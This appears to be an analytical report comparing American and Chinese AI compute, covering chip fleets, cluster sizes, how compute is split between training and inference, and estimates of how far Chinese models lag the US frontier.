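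When chips of different speeds train a model together, the faster ones also have to wait for the slower ones. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by measuring each chip's arithmetic speed, memory and connections, then assigning it a number of the model's layers to match. The division has to change whenever the mix of chips changes, which makes it hard to use whichever chips are idle in a given week.

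A developer also has to prepare and test one version of the training program for Nvidia's CUDA and another for Huawei's CANN. Zhou and colleagues' system picks the right version and settings for each site, but engineers still have to write and update the versions. Tom's Hardware expects the national platform may have to let customers choose between Nvidia and Huawei hardware instead of hiding the difference. This would work for separate jobs but wouldn't combine the two kinds of chip on one job.

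Even when the software works, different chips may not get exactly the same answers. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of a calculation can change the result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because it can't store 100,000,001 exactly. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1.

Chips from different makers add numbers in different orders and support different number formats, so the same calculation can give slightly different results. Training can usually tolerate small differences, since each batch gives only a noisy estimate of how to adjust the model. But they make it harder to tell a faulty chip from a normal one, and small errors can build up over a long run. Zhou and colleagues published only the speed of their mixed run, so their results don't show whether the model learned as well as it would have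 on one type of chip.

The white paper nevertheless concludes that separate ownership is becoming a greater constraint than differences in technology. Each data centre has its own job queue and priority rules. Suppose two training runs each need chips at both site A and site B. If one reserves the chips at A while the other reserves those at B, both will wait forever. Zhou and colleagues propose a central coordinator that aligns the queues and can interrupt less important jobs at every site at once.

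The coordinator works only if the owners let an outsider rearrange their queues and interrupt their customers' jobs. They also have to agree on how to divide the fees and who is responsible for customers' data. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and government adviser whom MERICS quotes, wants the state to coordinate these resources as it coordinated the development of China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

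### Horinger and Ulanqab as one cluster

Huawei's Horinger campus and VNET's Ulanqab campus show how distance and ownership compare as obstacles to joining data centres. Both probably use mostly Ascend 910Cs, so mixed hardware wouldn't be much of a problem. They are roughly 130 km apart in a straight line, and a fibre route between them might be about 200 km.

Together the two sites have about 204,000 H100e, around four fifths of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, on 35 trillion tokens. If it used DeepSeek's batch size and the chips did useful work at 30% of their peak speed, the two sites would process each batch in 6.2 seconds and finish the run in 40 days, not counting synchronisation. Ulanqab alone would need 66 days.

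With ordinary data parallelism, each site has to send 16 terabits of gradients to the other after every batch. The signal takes only a thousandth of a second to travel 200 km, so the link's capacity determines almost all the delay. The table assumes the chips stop computing while they exchange data.

| Capacity of the link | Time to send the gradients | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 terabits per second, like one Qingyang channel | 160 seconds | 3 years |
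| 4 terabits per second | 4 seconds | 65 days |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 50 days |
| 50 terabits per second, about one pair of fibres | 0.32 seconds | 42 days |

If the link carried less than about 4 terabits per second, the developer would do better to use Ulanqab alone. But a fast enough link would be cheap compared with the chips. At the cost per kilometre in Epoch AI's American design, 200 km of cable would cost about $12 million, while Horinger's 113,000 chips would cost over $2 billion at $20,000 each.

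DiLoCo might need only a single channel of 0.1 terabits per second. If the sites exchanged their changes once every 30 batches, they would have 186 seconds for a transfer that takes 160, as long as the chips kept working during the transfer. The resulting model might be slightly worse.

The calculation changes for the sparse models that Chinese developers prefer. If the model used only 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, every batch would need a twentieth of the computing but just as much communication, so ordinary data parallelism would need a link 20 times as fast. But there would be little reason to build one, because Horinger alone could finish the run in about five days.

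Ownership is the harder problem, because the developer would need every chip on both campuses for six weeks and different companies control them. Huawei controls Horinger, while VNET runs Ulanqab for a tenant that may be ByteDance. To join the two, ByteDance would have to persuade Huawei to clear its other customers off Horinger, and the benefit would be one training run finished 24 days sooner. The government could order the companies to cooperate, but other users would still lose the chips for those six weeks.

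Joining small data centres would take more negotiation and provide less computing power. Fifty centres with 2,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips each would have about 33,000 H100e in total, less than half as much as Horinger. Each centre could hold the model, which needs about 250 of these chips for training, but the developer would have to agree terms with up to fifty owners and build a fast link to every site.

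## How much of the fleet trains models and how much runs them

Fifty small data centres can serve users and do most of the computation for reinforcement learning (RL) without fast links between them, though they may be poorly suited to pretraining a model. The more of a country's compute goes to serving users and RL, the more its national total matters. The largest cluster would be the better measure if most of the compute went to a few giant training runs.

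### China's compute, counted by workload

ChinaTalk's second, demand-based estimate of China's compute is also the most detailed public estimate of how China's chips are used. ChinaTalk estimated how much computing each kind of work needs, then inferred how many chips China must own.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference running at any moment | Sum of all inference workloads | 237,000 |
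| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed base | 431,000 + 128,000, before rounding | 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The largest inference workload, at about 50,000 H100e, comes from companies building AI models into their own software. ChinaTalk had no Chinese data for this, so it started from OpenAI's report that about 200 organisations each used over a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 each used over 10 billion, which adds up to at least 290 trillion. If an H100 handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, OpenAI's business customers kept at least 41,000 H100s busy. ChinaTalk then added a rough allowance for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

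Casual users account for little inference compute. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million people who occasionally ask for a translation or use a photo filter need about 1,000 H100e in total. This looks too low, because if each person used 1,000 tokens a day, they would need nearly 16,000 H100e at the rate used for businesses. Even the higher figure is only 7% of inference compute.

The estimate for another 75,000 H100e, almost a third of inference, is close to guesswork. It includes 30,000 for recommendation systems on shopping and video apps, although many of these systems run on other kinds of chip. The other 45,000 are for surveillance, military and industrial uses. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and nobody outside the government knows how much of their video is processed on data-centre chips.

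To estimate training compute, ChinaTalk took the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised them by half, because it believed Chinese developers understate their computing. It then assumed several such runs a year at five large companies and smaller programmes at ten mid-sized developers and five state or military bodies. It also added video models, self-driving simulations and 50 million chip-hours of research. The total is 298 million chip-hours, or about 70 runs of V3's adjusted size. ChinaTalk assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours, so this work would need 128,000 H100e, about the size of the Ulanqab campus alone.

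On these figures, 77% of the chips in service are used for inference and 23% for training. The training share is probably an underestimate, because the developers whose accounts are public spend far more on research than on the runs that produce their released models.

### Why the agreement with the supply count is weak evidence

The last step divides the 558,000 H100e by 20%, which multiplies the figure by five. ChinaTalk describes the 20% as the share of chips China has bought that are working at a given moment, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because ChinaTalk divided inference by 55% and allowed for training clusters that stand idle eight months a year, so dividing by 20% counts some of the same idle time twice.

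Much less compute is in use at an average moment, 271,000 H100e in all. Inference uses 237,000 of this and training uses about 34,000 (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). The last column below divides the 271,000 instead.

| Share of all chips working | ChinaTalk's method | Dividing only the working chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
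| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the chips sold worldwide were not yet running. The 2.8 million figure could still be right if the 20% is the share of chips in service, but that would mean four fifths of China's chips were in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve.

ChinaTalk's two authors finished their estimates before sharing them, so neither adjusted a number to match the other. But the match proves little, because changing one uncertain percentage can put the demand estimate anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million, and almost any plausible supply count would have fallen in that range. The article acknowledges that both counts may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

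The two counts also define an H100 equivalent (H100e) differently. The supply count rates chips by arithmetic speed, while the demand estimate for business users is the number of H100s needed to produce a given amount of text. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e in the supply count but can generate text at least as fast as an H100. If Chinese companies do much of their inference on H20s, that work appears far larger in the demand estimate than in the supply count.

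ChinaTalk's projections for 2026 show the problem with using a fixed percentage. If inference grew fivefold and training stayed level, the method would put China's total at about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. The chips inside China in November probably totaled about 3 million H100e. Fivefold growth would need about 2.3 million in service, so either three quarters of China's chips are now in service, software has become more efficient, or some demand has gone unmet.

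### What American developers spend their compute on

For American developers, the best evidence comes from their spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so the last quarter was a projection. Part of the R&D figure is also a guess, because press reports gave $1 billion of research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two.

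OpenAI spent only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% of its R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of it went to final runs.

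| Developer | Period | Compute for R&D | Compute for serving users | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half of $16.3 billion | about half | n/a |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | n/a |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | n/a | 22.6% |
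| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | n/a | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is high mainly because of its video models, and without them it falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu wondered whether developers that follow the leaders can skip many experiments and put more of their compute into final runs, but three companies are too few to tell.

The table suggests that the gap between developers depends on which runs one counts. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute, but only about 15 and 18 times as much, respectively, on final runs. The estimates cover different periods and have wide margins of error, but a comparison of the largest training runs would make these Chinese developers look closer to OpenAI than a comparison of R&D compute spending would.

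OpenAI spent a larger share of its budget on serving users in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the split between R&D and inference was roughly even. This fits an earlier projection of about $9 billion for R&D, in an Epoch AI article on why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's research budget grew by about 80% while the training run for its flagship model shrank, so the size of that run would have wrongly suggested that OpenAI was cutting back.

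Anthropic still used most of its compute for R&D in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in that period and that less than a third of it served customers.

None of these accounts separates compute for experiments from compute for synthetic data or RL. Dean's "AI 2027" forecast separates them, but only as a prediction for late 2027. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed letting the public see how developers allocate compute, and released some of its own figures. During one week in July 2026, AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories don't show how many of the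 chips had to work together.

Much of the world's AI compute is not used to develop frontier models. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers were together using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, ranging from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. That was 38% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, their R&D used about 19% of the world total. If a tenth of that R&D compute went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs used about 2% of the world total.

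That 2% is an average over a year, but a training run uses all its chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months in 2024. OpenAI probably had about 200,000 H100e in the middle of that year, so the run occupied between a fifth and a half of them. Final training runs still made up only 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. A developer can therefore need a very large cluster for its largest run even if that run is a small share of its yearly compute spending.

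### Reinforcement learning as a job for many sites

The accounts classify reinforcement learning (RL) as R&D or training, but most of it can run in the same places as inference. One group of chips, the generators, produces the model's attempts at tasks. Another group, the trainer, adjusts the model's weights and sends the updated weights back to the generators. Only the trainer's chips have to exchange gradients at every step.

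The generators need little network bandwidth. Suppose the model has a trillion weights stored as 8-bit numbers, and a single channel of 100 gigabits per second, like those from Qingyang, connects the generators to the trainer. Sending a billion tokens of finished attempts, at four bytes per token, would take a third of a second. Sending the new weights back would take 80 seconds, and the generators could keep working with the old ones during that time. Their attempts would then come from a slightly outdated model. Training still works with some delay of this kind, but too much makes the scores a poor guide to how the current model should change.

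The share of chips needed for generation in RL depends on how efficiently the generating and training chips are used. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If both groups were equally efficient, training would need three quarters of the chips. But generation leaves most of a chip's arithmetic speed unused. Denain and Wu therefore assume that RL as a whole uses 5 to 20% of peak speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pretraining, and their appendix uses a lower range for RL.

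chip time = operations ÷ utilisation

With invented but reasonable values of 5% for generation and 30% for training, each token takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of generating time and 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 units of training time, so two thirds of the chips would be generating. If the developer also discarded half the attempts, for example because the model solved those tasks every time and had nothing to learn from them, the share of chips generating would rise to 80%.

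The company Prime Intellect tried this over the internet in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Outside contributors in several countries generated the attempts on their own machines, while one central cluster updated the weights. Each new version of the weights took about 14 minutes to reach the contributors, who kept generating with an older version until it arrived. Generation used roughly four times as much computing as the updates. The finished model was only slightly better than the one Prime Intellect started from, so the run is stronger evidence that work can be divided this way than that the method produces a leading model.

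A developer could therefore use many scattered chips for an RL run, as long as it also had one good cluster for the trainer. This weakens the case for measuring only the largest site, and more so as RL's share of training grows. That share was still modest in 2024. Epoch AI assumed then that the additional training for OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on.

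### Fleets that suit inference

China has unusually many chips that are better at running models than at training them. The clearest case is the roughly 1.5 million H20s it bought. They equal about 225,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but about 1.8 million in memory speed, because each H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for an H100.

The table makes the same comparison for Huawei's chips. It uses the memory speeds Huawei announced in 2025 for the 950 series and Epoch AI's projections for the number of chips in 2026.

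| Chips | Number | Arithmetic speed, in H100s | Memory speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, bought by April 2025 | 1,500,000 | 225,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Ascend 910C, sold by March 2026 | 907,000 | 690,000 | 870,000 |
| Ascend 950PR, made in 2026 | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, made in 2026 | 320,000 | 160,000 | 380,000 |

By owner, the United States had almost nine times as much compute as China at the end of 2025, counting 1.8 million H100e inside China. Counting the H20s by memory speed raises China's total to about 3.4 million and lowers the ratio to a little under five, assuming that all other chips in both countries have the H100's balance of memory and arithmetic. The lower ratio is probably more realistic for generating text. Counting this way would also lower Heim's tenfold ratio of AI workers.

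The H20 has no such advantage in reading long inputs. An AI agent working on a large program may read hundreds of thousands of tokens before it writes a few hundred. Developers can use different chips for reading and writing. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory, mainly for reading, and the 950DT for generating text and for training. Huawei's shortage of fast memory shows in the table, where 320,000 950DTs have slightly more combined memory speed than 750,000 950PRs.

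The American fleet is improving at inference too. Li found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew much faster than its 8-bit compute. The difference comes from newer chips, most of which China can't legally buy. The gap in inference may therefore have widened since 2025, even though the H20s had made it narrower than the gap in total compute.

H20s could also contribute to training by generating attempts for RL. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s and needs four times as much chip time for generation. Generation would then take another 80,000 H100s, or about 67,000 H20s if the chips are compared by memory speed. China has over 20 times that many H20s. Those 67,000 H20s would add only 10,000 H100e to a national total, and they would add nothing to a ranking of the largest clusters unless they were on the same campus as the H100s used for training.

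However, a fleet of this kind is less flexible. An American developer with 100,000 GB200s can serve users by day and train on the same chips at night, or use them all for a pretraining run. A Chinese company with H20s can't do much pretraining on them, however it arranges them. ChinaTalk expects China's training to depend on its best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so the country could have plenty of capacity to serve users but still be slow to train its next models.

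### Whether serving users also improves models

Inference for users may also contribute to model development, because users bring in money and data. A country that serves more people could develop better models later, in which case total compute would matter even to someone who cared only about the frontier.

In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and spent $1.8 billion on inference. Before salaries and other costs, that left $1.9 billion towards $5 billion of R&D compute, so investors had to pay for most of the research. By 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying for much more of the research. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Compute costs were 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*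 (Dina, 2026), which implies revenue of about $17 billion. If serving customers again took less than a third of the compute, it cost at most $3.3 billion, and the remaining revenue could cover all the R&D compute.

American developers can turn that money into more chips. Chinese developers find this harder because Huawei can't meet domestic demand and the American rule of November 2026 may close off much of the rented supply. More revenue would help one Chinese company outbid another for Ascends, but it wouldn't quickly increase how many Huawei can make. Gaining users therefore does less to expand training in China than in the United States, at least while chip supply limits Chinese developers more than money does.

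The data that inference produces is a weaker reason to count it. Users' requests help developers find where a model fails, and a coding session that ends in working software can become training material. But the value of this data doesn't grow in proportion to the computing used, because developers learn very little from the millionth request for a summary. Developers can also collect such data from a rival's model without serving any users themselves. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, 1,000 H100s running at ChinaTalk's rate could produce them all in about a week.

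In the short term, users and researchers compete for the same chips. R&D took almost three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference capacity, which will make it harder for every developer to divide its chips between the two uses. A developer with over a million H100e can run a large research programme while serving its customers, but Moonshot, with far fewer chips, had to turn new subscribers away.

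## Whether model performance has followed either measure

If computing power determined how good a country's models are, Chinese models should trail American ones by an amount that fits the gap in compute. Researchers usually measure the gap between models as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Recent estimates range from about two to eight months.

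### Estimates of the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score. It uses a statistical method from exam design to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. On this index, Heim's forecast that Chinese models would catch up by the end of 2025 was wrong.

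For 2026, Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by four months, or eight index points. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is still a fair guide to the gap between the two countries. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point gain would normally take seven months. The four-month lag suggests that American models were improving faster than usual. The scores are also imprecise. The range for DeepSeek-V3.2 is nine points wide, equal to almost eight months of progress.

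*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model on the Progress Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows until the next such release, so measuring it on release day gives its lowest value.

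Most of the other short estimates also rely on Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb puts open models 2 to 3.5 months behind on the company's Intelligence Index, down from nearly 10 months for DeepSeek V3. Alvin Graylin writes for the Asia Society that the gap between the countries has narrowed from 12–14 months to 2–3, but doesn't explain the calculation.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier, the longest lag among recent estimates for a particular Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 on two indexes and got very different results.

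| Model | Test | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months |

The choice of benchmarks explains most of the difference for V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that are not public. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, both scored 96% on one mathematics contest. But on the two non-public benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% in software and 46% against 79% in abstract reasoning.

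CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark by training on tasks that closely resemble it. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and Kan's team selected, but the team still prefers Fable 5 for its daily work.

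Kimi K3's score on the Intelligence Index also depends on how the index weights its tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and Chinese developers have concentrated on both. On difficult mathematics, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. A lag of four to eight months seems more believable than two months, because the shortest estimates depend on public benchmarks and release dates.

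### American models that the public can't use

All these estimates compare released models, and American developers may have better unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The public first got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, in June, three and a half months later.

Delays in releasing models distort the published lag only if they differ between the two countries. If American developers held models back for four months and Chinese developers for one, the true lag would be three months longer than the published one. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American developers could add about a month. But Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Long delays are not new, so withheld models can't easily explain why the published lag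 has shrunk.

eWeek reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, thinks the gap may be widening because American companies have models they haven't released. But any lead in unreleased models is hard to measure and may not last. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by November 2026.

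### Converting months into compute

To compare the lag with the gap in compute, suppose that the compute behind leading American models grows 4.5-fold a year, close to McGuire's figure of 4.2. Suppose also that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of three each year. The compute ratio behind a given lag then depends on whether Chinese developers have the latest methods:

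ratio if Chinese methods are as old as the lag = 4.5^(months ÷ 12)

ratio if both countries use the latest methods = (4.5 × 3)^(months ÷ 12)

A seven-month lag in model performance implies that American developers use 2.4 times as much compute as Chinese developers if the Chinese developers' methods are also seven months old, and 4.6 times as much if their methods are current. With seven-month-old methods, a Chinese developer needs as much compute as an American developer used seven months ago, and American compute has since grown 2.4-fold. With current methods, it needs only about half as much to match the older American model, so the ratio is about twice as large. A given lag therefore implies a larger compute gap when Chinese developers keep up better with new methods.

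Epoch AI's estimates for individual models offer a rough check on the growth rates. xAI's Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, which is growth of 3.9-fold a year. But GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, or growth of 1.6-fold a year. At that lower rate, a seven-month lag would imply a ratio of only 1.3 for compute alone and 2.5 with better methods included. The factor of three a year for better methods looks reasonable. A March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 outscored the two-year-old original GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute, which requires an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year or more.

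The calculation can also be reversed to predict the lag from each measure of compute. The table shows the results, assuming both countries put the same share of their compute into their best models.

| Measure | US–China ratio | Predicted lag, latest methods | Predicted lag, older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading developer | 3.5 | 6 months | 10 months |
| Largest site, December 2025 | 3.8 | 6 months | 11 months |
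| National total by access | 5 | 7 months | 13 months |
| National total by location | 7 | 9 months | 16 months |
| National total by owner | 8–9 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Largest site, November 2026 | 12 | 11 months | 20 months |

The predictions based on older methods are all longer than the observed lag, so Chinese developers are probably using methods nearly as good as American ones. With the latest methods, three different measures predict a lag of six or seven months, which fits Epoch AI's average, so we can't tell from the average which of them is right. A lag of two months would imply a compute ratio of 1.5, smaller than any measure gives, and a lag of eight months would imply 5.7. If withheld models brought the true lag to ten months, the implied ratio would be nearly 9, the same as the ratio of national totals by owner.

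Changes over time are more revealing, and so far the lag has not followed the largest site. The ratio between the largest sites tripled in the eleven months to November 2026, which should have raised the lag from 6 months to 11. Instead, Raschka's figure for the lag fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers planned and trained these models while the ratio was smaller, so the growth of Colossus 2 may still show up in models released in 2027.

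Comparisons within the United States also count against a simple link between compute and model quality. Amazon had the world's largest AI site in March 2026. Its open-weight model Ergo, released in December, was 175 days behind the best closed models, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. But Amazon rents out much of its compute and may not have put its full effort into Ergo.

### The size of Chinese training runs

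DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. The table compares that run with later ones. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to complete each run in 90 days at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Model | Released | Operations | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7,700 |
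| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 184,000 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 24,000 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2,100 |
| LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | 1 × 10^25 | 3,700 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 2 × 10^25 | 7,400 |

Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and those for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are no more certain. The LongCat and K3 figures leave out reinforcement learning, and the K3 figure assumes that Moonshot used about as much data as Meituan did for LongCat. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. LongCat has almost the same total and uses almost as many per token, so training V4 Pro would also have taken about 10^25 operations if DeepSeek used the same amount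 of data.

On these estimates, Kimi K3's run was about the same size as GPT-4's, which took place more than three years earlier. A cluster of 7,400 H100s has only 6% of the compute at Ulanqab, China's largest known site, so even the largest of these Chinese runs would have fitted there easily. Meituan's run used more than 50,000 chips only because each chip was weak. Chinese companies may have done bigger runs without disclosing them, but the size of the largest site doesn't seem to have held back the Chinese models that outsiders know most about.

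Run size is also a poor predictor of model quality. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much compute as K3. If both used the same methods, that ratio would put K3 about 15 months behind an American run of Grok 4's size done at the same time as K3's. By scaling01's estimate, K3 came a year after Grok 4 and scored about eight points higher, which equals about seven months of progress at the frontier's average rate. K3 was therefore only about five months further behind the frontier than Grok 4 had been. Experiments, data and reinforcement learning account for much of a model's quality, and a developer can do much of that work on scattered chips.

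Chinese researchers complain mostly about how much compute they have in total. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that Chinese developers were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which left little for research. eWeek reports that speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful, but said Chinese developers also lacked the appetite for risk needed to find a new approach, a problem that more chips might not solve.

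### Learning from American models

Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as distillation, could keep the lag short even if the compute gap is large. An American developer might have its model try a difficult task a thousand times before it finds a good solution. A Chinese developer can get a similar solution from that model with one request and train on it. The Chinese model then benefits from American computing that isn't included in counts of Chinese chips.

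There is good evidence that Chinese developers distill American models, but little about how much it matters. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of it, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. scaling01 found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute, but looked only at the two fastest-improving Chinese developers. Distillation would help explain the faster improvement, but so would the fact that it is easier to repeat an advance than to make it first.

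Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. Researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers, and Graylin says most developers train on one another's outputs. The publication share shows that Chinese researchers could make these advances themselves, but it doesn't show that they did so without American outputs.

Cybersecurity may be an ability that distillation does not transfer well. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested how well models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. The public versions of those American models have safeguards against such work, so a rival can collect few examples to copy. Moonshot, K3's developer,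 may also have given cybersecurity less attention. The gap in cybersecurity was somewhat longer than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

Greater efficiency is a weaker explanation for the short lag. Moonshot found a new way to connect a model's layers that gave the same performance with 20% less training compute. But such a gain shortens the lag only while American developers don't have it or don't need it, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods. Models with equal scores can also differ in size. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as scaling01 believes Claude Opus 4.8 has, and it needs more text to reason through a problem.

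Rented foreign chips have a clearer effect, because they lower the national ratio from almost nine to about five. If both sides use the latest methods, that difference corresponds to nearly three months of lag. If the American rule of November 2026 cut off all this rented compute, and total compute does limit Chinese developers, their models should go from about seven months behind to about ten.
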